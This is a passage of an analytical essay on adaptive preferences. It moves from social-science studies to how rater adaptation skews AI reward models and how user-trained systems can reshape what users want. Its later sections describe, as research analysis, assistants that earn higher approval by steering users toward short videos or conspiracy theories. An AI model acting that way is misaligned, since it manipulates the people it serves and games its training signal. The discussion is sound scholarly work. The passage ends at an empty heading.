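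Before the classes began, about 80 per cent of the boys and 60 per cent of the girls agreed that a woman's most important role is to be a good homemaker. A few months after the classes ended, 29.9 per cent of the answers from pupils who had taken them opposed equality, compared with 35.4 per cent in the other schools, so the classes changed about one such answer in six. Two years later the effect was nearly as large overall, but it had lasted better among boys than among girls.

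Pupils who have attended 27 classes on equality know what an interviewer hopes to hear. To check whether this affected their answers, Dhar and colleagues had asked pupils at the outset whether they had various implausibly good qualities, such as never feeling irritated when someone asks a favour. Pupils who claimed many of these qualities also expressed more support for equality, presumably in part to make a good impression. But the classes had about the same effect on them as on other pupils, which suggests that most of the change was sincere.

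The evidence from the pupils' behaviour is weaker. The researchers gave the girls an application form for a college scholarship, and those who had taken the classes were 3.1 percentage points more likely to submit it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also invited all the pupils to add their names by telephone to a newspaper petition against dowries. About 15 per cent of the pupils in the other schools did so, and the share was barely higher among those who had taken the classes. Some pupils may sincerely oppose dowries but not want their relatives to see their names in the paper.

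Girls who had taken the classes also reported more sexual harassment. Dhar and colleagues suspect that these girls had become more likely to recognise it, but can't rule out that they were harassed more, since the programme had encouraged boys and girls to mix. If the first explanation is right, girls in the other schools, like the Singur widows, reported less harm than they suffered.

### What a changed attitude shows about the earlier one

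Suppose a woman in one of these villages believes that a wife who neglects her children deserves a beating, then changes her mind after a year of watching city families on television. Her earlier view depended on never having seen families live any other way, so it was poor evidence that beatings do women no harm. An official who cited it as a reason to do nothing would have been relying on her lack of information.

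But the change doesn't show that the new view is right. Television and teachers can move people's views in any direction. Dhar and colleagues mention research on Chinese students whose textbooks aimed to instil pro-Communist views. As adults, these students thought better of their government and worse of free markets. That change lasted too, so we can't tell from how long a new attitude lasts whether people learned something or were indoctrinated.

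We have to look at how people came to change their minds. The classes in Haryana favoured one side, and most pupils couldn't opt out. But they also taught facts that pupils could check, such as who did the washing in their own homes, and they let pupils argue. Dewey would have counted both practices in their favour. A textbook that leaves out what happened to the government's critics does neither. Anyone who approves of the Haryana classes because equality is good for girls relies, as Nussbaum openly does, on a view about which results are good.

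### Sour grapes in the laboratory

Surveys show that preferences differ with people's conditions, but rarely show why. Elster was concerned with one particular cause, that people think less of something because they can't have it. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent looked for this effect in six experiments with 1,304 participants, published in 2020. They told some participants, chosen at random, that they had done badly on a practice round of a test. These participants expected a top score in the next round to make them less happy than the others did. But when the researchers then told participants that they had achieved a top score, those told earlier that they had done badly were as happy about it as everyone else.

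The failure had changed what people expected to feel, but not what they felt. This fits Elster's test for adaptation, because the desire returned once its object was available. It also suggests that the cleaner who says he isn't bothered about a raise may be wrong about how much he would enjoy one. However, a practice test takes minutes and little depends on it, so the experiments show that the process exists but not what happens to someone after thirty years of refusals.

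People may also come to like things they can't avoid, an effect psychologists call "sweet lemons". Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of whether Bush or Gore would win. Both supporters and opponents of a candidate rated his presidency as more desirable when they had read that it was more likely. People who didn't much care about the election did not do this, which fits the idea that people adjust their preferences to cope with disappointment.

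Kristin Laurin (2018) questioned people shortly before and shortly after San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles, Ontario banned smoking in more public places, and Donald Trump took office for the first time. In each case, attitudes towards the change became more favourable, including among people who had opposed it. People had known for weeks what was coming and had learned almost nothing more about it, so new information is unlikely to explain the shift.

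This evidence doesn't show that people changed their rankings. A Gore supporter who raises his rating of a Bush presidency from 2 to 3 may still give Gore an 8. Treating his higher rating of Bush as consent would be the same mistake an economist makes in treating two equally satisfied people as equally well off.

The theory behind these experiments is also in some doubt. Elster explained sour grapes by cognitive dissonance, which predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change that opinion more if they felt free to refuse. In 2024, researchers in 39 laboratories ran this classic experiment with nearly 5,000 people. People did move towards what they had written, but having a choice made no difference to how far they moved. This doesn't refute the studies of failure and elections, which used other methods, but it makes the reason people adapt less certain.

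### Do the worst-off defend the system most?

If people come to accept what they can't change, those whom a society treats worst might have the most to accept. Jost and other psychologists developed this idea into system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the social order they live in as fair. In its strongest form, the theory predicts that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend the order more than privileged people do, because they would otherwise have to live with the thought that they suffer for no good reason. Jost and several colleagues reported in 2003 that in some American surveys, poorer people were more likely than richer people to say that large differences in pay are necessary.

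In 2013, Mark Brandt tested the prediction that disadvantaged people trust their governments and other institutions more than advantaged people do, using two long-running American surveys and another that covered 65 countries. He compared people by income, education, social class, race and sex, and found no consistent tendency for the disadvantaged to be more trusting. Where status made a difference, people of higher status were often the more trusting, as one would expect if people approve of arrangements that benefit them.

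Brandt's findings count heavily against the claim that the worst-off are generally the firmest defenders of the system, but they don't rule out adaptation among disadvantaged people. For example, a labourer might trust the government at 3 out of 10 while her landlord trusts it at 6. If her trust would have been 1 had she never needed to accept her circumstances, she has adapted a good deal, even though she still trusts the government less than her landlord does. To detect this, a researcher would need to know how much she would have trusted it otherwise, and a survey of attitudes at one time can't show that.

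Trust in institutions is also very different from a judgement about one's own life. The labourer may think every politician is corrupt and still tell an interviewer that she is content.

### Preferences people keep to themselves

Someone who has given up hope and someone who is afraid to speak may give an interviewer the same answer. Common practice can also mislead an observer about what people want. In 2018, few Saudi women worked outside the home, but when Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked 500 young married men in Riyadh in private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to. Most of the men underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed.

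The researchers then told half of the men, chosen at random, how many of the others agreed. Each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a service that would help her find a job. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. A few months later, 16 per cent of the wives of men who had heard the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives.

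These men already had a preference and concealed it because each believed that the others would disapprove. Some of them acted on it after learning a single number, while the classes in Haryana took two and a half years to change one answer in six. When people conceal a preference, their behaviour can therefore look as firmly rooted as an old custom and still change in an afternoon.

Dhar and colleagues cite this study and another that found a similar misunderstanding in India. In their own survey, they asked pupils both what they thought about women having jobs and what they believed their community thought. Among girls, the classes raised support for women's employment by 8 percentage points but did not noticeably change what they believed about the community. Some pupils who had come to favour women's employment expected other people to stop them from acting on that view. In a few years,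 such a girl might be a young wife who stays at home and tells an interviewer that she prefers to. She wouldn't have adapted in Elster's sense, since she would still want a job.

Researchers have ways of finding out what people won't say aloud. To learn whether boys had harassed girls, Dhar and colleagues gave the boys a list of statements and asked only how many were true. One group's list had an extra statement about harassment, so the difference between the groups' average counts gave the share who counted that statement as true, without any boy having to admit it to anyone. This method works for groups but can't show what any one person is hiding. With the labourer, an interviewer would do better to ask what she thinks her neighbours would say if she went to the evening school.

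### How deep adaptation goes, and how long it lasts

Nobody has measured what share of deprived people have adapted preferences, and the studies differ too much to calculate it from them. In the larger studies, the average changes are mostly moderate. Newly disabled people seem to regain at most half of the satisfaction they lost, and after forty-five years of Communism in the East, East and West Germans disagreed with each other only somewhat more than they disagreed among themselves. Adaptation so thorough that the labourer would want neither a school nor anything it could bring her may well exist, but these averages give no reason to think it is typical.

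Even moderate adaptation can long outlast its cause. Dewey expected old habits to survive a revolution until a new generation had grown up. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that East and West German views would converge 20 to 40 years after reunification if the gap kept closing at the rate they saw between 1997 and 2002. About two thirds of the convergence came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

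Convergence then slowed. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East and West Germans had moved clearly closer since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. People who had answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence on any of the five questions. Those who were going to change their minds seem to have mostly done so within twelve years of reunification. On some questions, young adults born after reunification to East German parents wanted more from the state than those with West German parents. They can't have adapted to a regime that ended before they were born, so they probably learned these views at home, as Dewey would have predicted.

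In Haryana, researchers went back to the former pupils eight years later, when they were about 20. *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools* reports that the classes had no effect on how much education the young women had received or whether they had jobs. The boys' and girls' views had changed, but the colleges, employers and older relatives who decide such things had changed little. Another Indian school programme, Meena Manch, may have done more. According to GlobalDev, a development research blog, young women who took part were four to six percentage points more likely to be free to go alone to markets, clinics or friends outside their village, and they also gained economically.

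The Haryana classes didn't raise the girls' ambitions either, because those ambitions were already high, which counts against a simple theory of adaptation. When the girls were about 12, 72 per cent of them expected to have a white-collar job at 25, although only 29 per cent of the pupils' mothers worked full time. They had grown up with the customs and shortages that are supposed to shrink what people want, but so far their hopes had not shrunk. However, they had not yet applied for a job or asked a husband's permission to take one. If one of them says as an adult that she never wanted to work, researchers can check that against what she said as a child.

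## What AI systems learn when the people giving feedback have adapted

Researchers can compare what a young woman in Haryana says about work with what she said at twelve. Companies that train AI systems on people's judgements seldom have earlier answers for comparison. They show someone two answers to a question, ask which she prefers, and use her choice to adjust the system. If her circumstances have lowered what she expects from life, the system may learn to give other people advice that suits those low expectations.

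### From a choice to a score

Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict how a text continues. Learning from human feedback then takes four steps:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question.
2. A person, the rater, reads both and chooses the one she thinks better.
3. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*.
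4. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

When they fit the reward model, developers assume that scores and choices are related like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

A rater is expected to choose A half the time if the two scores are equal, about 73 per cent of the time if A scores 1 unit more, and about 95 per cent of the time if it scores 3 units more. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Developers adjust the scores until the predicted percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible. They then use the scores in place of raters, so they can train the language model on answers that nobody reads. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, but they still need the same kind of data.

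The formula is a special case of what AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. On this assumption, the probability that a person makes a choice is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the expected utility of the choice and *β* measures how reliably she picks the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and *β* = 1, this gives the formula above.

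The formula allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the gap between the answers widens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from the best choice in systematic ways. Adaptation can cause this, since it may push a rater's judgement in the same direction every time, and the formula has no term for that.

### Where custom and narrowed options enter

What an AI system learns from feedback depends heavily on who the raters are, and researchers often don't say. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 papers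 gave the number of raters, usually below 100. One group of developers did acknowledge aligning their model, GPT-3, with the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

These percentages probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because Smart and colleagues looked for papers that cited four influential works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. They also included nothing later than 2024. Their readers agreed on about 86 per cent of papers when judging whether values meant preferences or principles, but on only about half when judging whether a paper treated values as fixed. Still, a developer who doesn't record who the raters were can't find out later whether they had adapted to anything.

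Raters can also only choose between the answers they see. Suppose a patient asks about a toothache, and both answers assume the dentist will pull the tooth. A rater can pick the kinder or clearer one, but her choice can't show that she would have preferred an answer explaining how to save the tooth in one visit.

Developers' instructions also shape raters' choices. Smart and colleagues found that many researchers had adopted the criteria "helpful, harmless and honest" from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. A rater still has to decide what would be helpful to a woman whose husband hits her. If the instructions also ask for realistic advice, the rater may mark down answers that suggest anything women in that position don't usually get.

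Raters apply the norms they have learned. Like the young husbands in Riyadh, they may also choose what they think other people approve of. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when a correction threatens their status or identity. An answer that tells a resigned person she is right to be resigned therefore has an advantage before she considers its merits.

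Some developers now use AI models as judges in place of people. Smart and colleagues worry that this leaves people fewer ways to contest the values in a system. Using AI judges is also unlikely to remove the effects of adaptation, because the models learned from what people wrote and, in many cases, from what people preferred.

### A rater who has stopped asking for a raise

A woman who cleans offices at a motorcycle factory asked for a raise three times and was refused each time. In the evenings she earns a little extra by rating answers for an AI company. One question comes from someone in a similar position who asks what to do after a third refusal. Answer A is to find out what other employers pay and ask again together with colleagues. Answer B is to stop dwelling on money and enjoy the good things about the job.

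Suppose that following A would be better for her than following B by 1 unit on the reward model's scale. If she judged by that alone, she would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. But the refusals have shifted her judgement by 2 units towards B, so she chooses as if B were better by 1 unit:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2))) ≈ 0.27

A reward model fitted to choices like hers learns a difference of −1. With 100 such comparisons, the estimate will usually fall within about 0.45 of −1, and with 10,000, within about 0.05. More data makes the developers surer of the figure but doesn't move it towards +1.

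If 80 per cent of the raters have adapted as she has and 20 per cent have not, together they choose A in about 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 73 = 36 per cent of cases, which corresponds to a score difference of about −0.57. The raters who haven't adapted bring the difference closer to zero, but in this example they would have to outnumber the others to make A score higher.

Training can then turn a moderate majority for B into a model that almost always gives B. Developers often penalise the model for straying too far from how it wrote before. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, a standard version of this training produces odds of exp(0.57/*λ*) to 1 in favour of B, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With *λ* = 0.1, that is about 300 to 1. Although more than a third of the choices favoured A, almost every user who asks will get B, including those who still want a raise and could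 get one.

The order of the scores reverses only when the shift is larger than the real difference. The surveys of disabled people and of East Germans suggested that adaptation is often moderate. If the refusals had shifted the rater's judgement by only half a unit, she would still choose A about 62 per cent of the time, and the model would learn to favour the better advice, though too weakly. But if A were better by only a quarter of a unit, the same shift would put B ahead. Moderate adaptation is therefore most likely to reverse the order when one answer is only slightly better than the other.

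### Why the choices cannot show which explanation is right

Let *w* stand for how much better A is for the rater and *a* for the amount by which adaptation, or any other steady influence, shifts her judgement. Her choices depend only on the sum *w* + *a*. Many pairs of values give the same sum:

| Explanation | *w* | *a* | How often she chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, and she has adapted | +1 | −2 | 27% |
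| B is better, and she has not adapted | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| A is much better, and she has adapted thoroughly | +4 | −5 | 27% |
| B is much better, but something has made A attractive to her | −2 | +1 | 27% |

Since each explanation predicts the same choices, no number of choices can favour one over another. Someone who starts out thinking the first two are equally likely should still think so after a million comparisons. If she prefers simple explanations, she will settle on the one without adaptation, which in this example is false.

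AI researchers know the general problem that different explanations can fit a person's behaviour equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even favouring simple models can't rule out absurd explanations, such as that the person is trying to get as little as possible of what she wants.

Comparing raters can show developers that there are two groups, but not which group judges the advice better. If each rater judged hundreds of similar pairs, developers could see that some chose A about 27 per cent of the time and others about 73 per cent. They could also ask who had been refused a raise, but a history of refusals doesn't prove that the first group is wrong. The refusals may have changed what is good for those raters as well as what they prefer, as losing her sight did for the pilot.

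The developers need evidence about *w* or *a* other than the choices. They could ask the rater why she chose B, or follow people who tried each kind of advice and see how they were living a year later. They could also offer the raise, as the factory might with the cleaner. To interpret what they find, they need a view about which reasons are good and which results matter, and they can't get that view from the choices.

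### When a system misreads the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a related error in robots that infer people's goals from what they do. In one example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

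Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people and robots on grids of 400 squares, some of which contained lava. The simulated person took the best available route, and the robot inferred what the person cared about from that choice, sometimes with a wrong list of the available routes. The median loss was zero for every type of error tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter what it did next. But a few losses were very large. The worst came when the robot's list included the best route, which the person couldn't take, and left out some routes the person could take. In the extreme case, the robot treated the person's choice as the worst one possible and learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

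A system that assumed the labourer could have become a teacher would make the same mistake about her choice of field work. Freedman and colleagues' solution would be to correctly identify the options she had. For many deprived people, that would correct much of the error without any theory of welfare.

Developers know which two answers a rater chose between, but she may not regard what an answer recommends as a real possibility. Suppose a rater has been refused a raise, and answer A recommends asking again with colleagues. This may seem so hopeless to her that she dismisses A without considering what a raise would do for her. The developers could ask her to suppose that asking would work. If she then chose A, they would have misread her options, but her ranking of the outcomes would be intact. If she still chose B, the refusals might have changed what she wants, and knowing exactly which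 options she saw as possible wouldn't remove that influence from the data.

### Gabriel's case against following preferences

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, brought adaptive preferences into the discussion of what AI systems should aim at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six possible aims: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values. Gabriel objects to revealed preferences because people want things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Citing Sen on the last point, Gabriel argues that a system that responded to adapted preferences could be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

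Gabriel describes the argument as being about "what people really want or deserve". Begon's distinction between welfare and justice separates these two questions. How much harm an adapted preference does therefore depends partly on what the AI system is for. A personal assistant that helped the hungry widow feed her children first might be serving her well. But it would be a serious mistake for a system that helped a ministry divide food between villages to treat her modest request as a measure of what she was owed.

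Asking what the woman would want if she were informed raises the problems already described for idealised preferences. Gabriel adds that a person can be perfectly informed and pursue her aims efficiently, and still have aims that harm her.

### What a system could aim at instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. This would help in the dentist's case, because a good dentist tells a patient that he can save her tooth even if she has asked him to pull it and would be satisfied if he did. An assistant that followed a similar standard would mention what other employers pay, whether or not its raters liked hearing it.

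Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold harmful values, the procedure may simply endorse them. Adaptation makes this more likely, since people who expect little may also ask for little in the negotiation. Roles are also customs, and for centuries the standards of a good wife or a good servant helped keep people's expectations low. Many who lived under those standards would have defended them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could insist on fair conditions for the negotiation, but then much of the protection against harmful values would come from those conditions rather than from the negotiation itself.

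A different approach is to record why people want things. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that when someone puts her career before her relationships, her preference ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They recommend "thick models of value", which include the reasons behind a value and how it connects to other values. In one method they describe, an AI model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer looks for what people would pay attention to in choosing what to say, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than labels like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The method counts something as a value only if the person cares about it as more than a means to something else.

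This sort of interview might well reveal that the woman chose B because she thinks asking is hopeless, not because she thinks money is unimportant. It would help less in a case like Khader's, where a woman believes that women ought to eat less than men. She could sincerely give thick reasons for her belief, explaining that modesty is part of living well and connecting it with her religion and her love for her family. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who correct preferences for relying on outside judgements about what counts as full information, but they would need an outside judgement too if they wanted to reject her value. They allow that one value can improve on another by correcting an error or omission, so they could ask her whether her idea of modesty leaves anything out. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

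Kazeev and Phan would have AI systems follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal. They propose a fixed minimum that no local preference may override, above which systems could adapt to different cultures. They say the system should aim at competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and developers should judge a business plan by whether the business survives, not by whether the customer liked the plan. They also discuss *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs or services in parts of the Middle East. They regard tolerance of it as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and argue that a system trained on that tolerance would help keep those institutions in place. Some of their evidence shows only that people in four countries think *wasta* is common, which even people who hate it could report.

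Their floor would improve the advice in the rater's case if B rested on a false belief about wages. But Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the results that matter for the user's own goal, so B may be the more competent answer if the woman's goal is to stop being upset about money. The floor can correct her beliefs about the world, but it doesn't change her adapted goal.

The floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness also doesn't settle all the cases its proponents use to argue for it. They mention that parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so respect for the law wouldn't stop a system from recommending physical punishment there. Accurate information about the damage would help, but the system would also have to treat the child's health as more important than the parent's goal of quick obedience. That judgement about welfare doesn't follow from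 accuracy, honesty or lawfulness.

Developers could make such judgements directly and train systems to promote people's objective interests. Gabriel lists health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and self-worth, and thinks people disagree less about these than about most questions of value. In the rater's case, developers could check whether people who followed each kind of advice could afford rent and a dentist. This would give them evidence about *w* that didn't come from anyone's adapted choice.

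Gabriel's own objection is that a person's interests don't determine what a system should do for her. Stealing might be in her interest, but she would still have no right to the system's help with it. The system would also need principles for resolving conflicts between people. If she has adapted, Marcuse's problem of who may judge arises as well. The list leaves room for disagreement about how to weigh relationships against income, and a company that settled this for millions of users would have more influence than any district commissioner. Since autonomy is on the list, the system would at least have a reason to tell the woman about her options before acting on any view of what is good for her.

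### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have published rules that go beyond giving users what they ask for. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training Claude. Under these rules, Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, her final goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, her autonomy and her well-being. It should give appropriate weight to her "long-term flourishing" without being paternalistic or dishonest. If she wants something done in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may say so but should then do it her way. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

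They treat reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it unless she has said she wants to improve her own skills. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it matters for her to have other support too.

Claude is supposed to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, so that it can care for users without imposing a particular idea of the good life. Askell and colleagues say that people often regard flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. Dewey might have liked the emphasis on growth, but he would have noticed that this wisdom consists of customs, including a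 great deal of advice telling wives to be patient. It also includes the writings of people who rejected that advice, so a system trained on both could at least tell a user that people have disagreed about it.

OpenAI announced an updated version of its rules, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). The update is organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes the first as the foundation, and explains it as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following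 relevant social and professional norms.

These values can conflict when the rater has adapted. If she mainly wants peace of mind, faithfulness to her intent favours B. Supporting her agency favours telling her what other employers pay. Following social norms could favour either, depending on whether the norm is that employees don't make a fuss or that a good adviser mentions all the options. The new version also explains how models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user prefers. This could help a model detect that she used to want a raise, or it could lead the model to treat her having given up on one as a settled preference.

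Examples of hard cases would show how OpenAI wants its models to resolve conflicts between considerations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples don't do this, because several considerations support the same answer. Mowshowitz also finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Askell and colleagues say that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, because training is difficult. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is looking for training methods to help. Edelman and colleagues doubt that rules in ordinary language can reliably guide a model at all. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam,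 an instruction to be helpful could support giving them, refusing or explaining the underlying ideas.

### Would she endorse it on reflection?

The test of reflection works well when a person's desires conflict with her considered view. Someone who scrolls through videos until three in the morning may say at breakfast that she wishes she hadn't. A system can learn from the difference between what she did and what she said, and can detect that something is wrong without a theory of welfare.

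Thorough adaptation removes that difference. The woman who chose B may think about it for a week and still choose B, because she still has the same expectations. In the example, reflection would have to undo more than half of the 2-unit shift before she became more likely to choose A. If it undid a quarter, she would still choose B about 62 per cent of the time, so the developers would usually find that she preferred the worse advice even after reflection.

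Using a system to predict what a user whose preferences have adapted would endorse adds a further source of error, because the system has to rely on what other people have written or chosen, and many of them may have adapted as she has. Even an accurate prediction could then be no better evidence of her welfare than her original choice. The prediction could also be wrong in favor of the company offering the product, if someone there finds it convenient to believe that users would endorse spending more time with it.

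So the standard can't show that what a person endorses is good for her. It still helps protect her from being exploited through wishes she would disown, and it becomes more informative if the system helps her reflect by giving her facts and options she hasn't had and leaving the conclusion to her. This is close to OpenAI's description of human agency and to Khader's advice to outsiders. Helping people reflect may also change what they want, so developers have to ask whether the system has informed them or steered them.

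In the rater's case, the system could give an answer other than A or B. It could say what similar jobs pay nearby, explain that employees sometimes have more success when they ask together, and mention the risks of trying. Then it could ask whether the person wants help with asking again or with accepting the present wage. If she chose the second, it could help her with that. The rater might like this answer better than A or B, since it includes the advice she prefers, or she might find the wage comparison tactless and mark the answer down. The developers would then need more information than the rating itself to decide well whether to train on it.

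## When the system that learns preferences also changes them

The rater who might find the wage comparison tactless is judging an answer meant for someone else. Developers can also train a system on the reactions of its own users, such as their ratings, their clicks or how soon they come back. A user may return to the same system every day for years, and what she sees there can change what she likes. Her later reactions then come from her changed preferences, and the developers train on those too:

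system acts → user's preferences shift → user reacts → developers train on the reaction → system acts

A system's behaviour varies a little from one conversation to the next, and training strengthens whatever led to better reactions. Some variations do well because they give the user more of what she wanted, and others because they lead her to want something easier to supply. If the score records only her approval, training strengthens both kinds, even if nobody intends it to.

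Elster pointed out that the labourer's resignation could benefit her landlord without that benefit being its cause. In a system trained on approval, however, the benefit does help explain the behaviour. If an assistant gets better ratings by making people easier to please, training preserves that habit because it raises ratings.

### Ten weeks under two policies

Suppose the woman on the assembly line asks an AI assistant how to spend her free evenings and scores each week out of 10. Under policy 1, the assistant would leave her tastes alone and suggest things she already enjoys, such as playing cards with the neighbours. Under policy 2, it would spend the first few days getting her to like short videos, which it can supply endlessly.

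| | Score per week | Total over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, by her old tastes | 6 | 60 |
| Policy 2, by her new tastes | 9 | 90 |
| Policy 2, by her old tastes | 2 | 20 |

Developers who add up the scores she gives each week will compare 60 with 90 and train the assistant to follow policy 2. If she could have judged both policies before the first week, she would have compared 60 with 20 and chosen policy 1. Neither comparison is mistaken, so asking her for more scores won't settle which policy is better.

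Suppose instead that policy 2 gets her to like novels. By her old tastes, an evening with a novel is as dull as an evening of videos was, and by her new tastes it is as enjoyable as the videos became. The numbers are the same, but many people who objected to the videos would be glad about the novels.

A compromise would be to count both sets of tastes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. The weight given to her new tastes, *w*, would have to be chosen on other grounds. Policy 2 is then worth 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*), which is more than 60 when *w* is above about 57 per cent.

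### A model of people whose standards can change

Developers usually assume a single reward function, which gives a number to each thing the system does, and look for the policy with the highest expected total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, *R*θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system. When the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, it affects both the next situation and her next cognitive state, with probabilities

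*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which reward functions count before any policy can be the best one.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would score the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third on. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist, although he would have hated the idea at the start.

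Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then maximising her scores over a long enough period always favours changing her. A large initial loss only lengthens the period needed. Even if the switch to videos lowered the woman's score by 100 points in the first week, a gain of 3 points a week would make up for it by week 34.

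Developers might try to avoid the problem by training the system to consider only the near future. This rules out influence whose benefits come much later, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. A website that counts only today's clicks will do best with misleading headlines, even if readers stop trusting it by next month. Counting the later losses would discourage such headlines.

### Eight definitions of alignment

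Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The table applies them to the woman and her videos. It assumes that without the assistant, her tastes would have stayed the same and she would have scored her evenings at 5 a week.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Policy in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | 2 | Favours turning people into ones who give higher scores |
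| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to the whole period | 2 | Ignores what she thought before she changed |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | 1 | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgement she would have had without the system | 1 | Gives up on helping her to improve on it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | 1 | Often leaves the system little to do |
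| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring the future | 2 | Allows influence that works at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody has picked | Depends on the standard | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement she could come to have | Not 2 | Often permits only doing nothing |

Initial reward can lead a system to influence what a person wants, even though it looks like the safest choice because a system that ignores future preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still believes in some unhealthy ways of thinking. It may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is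 to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system guided by this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it, even though he will hate being a poet.

The last definition, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. The videos fail this test because they score 20 points under her old tastes, compared with 50 for evenings without the assistant. Unfortunately, the novels fail it for the same reason, and much of education would too.

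As the previous section explained, developers can't tell from a rater's choices whether the rater has adapted. But even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and exactly how they change, the problem remains, so better measurement alone won't solve it. Their examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often real systems fail in these ways.

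### What training on approval has produced

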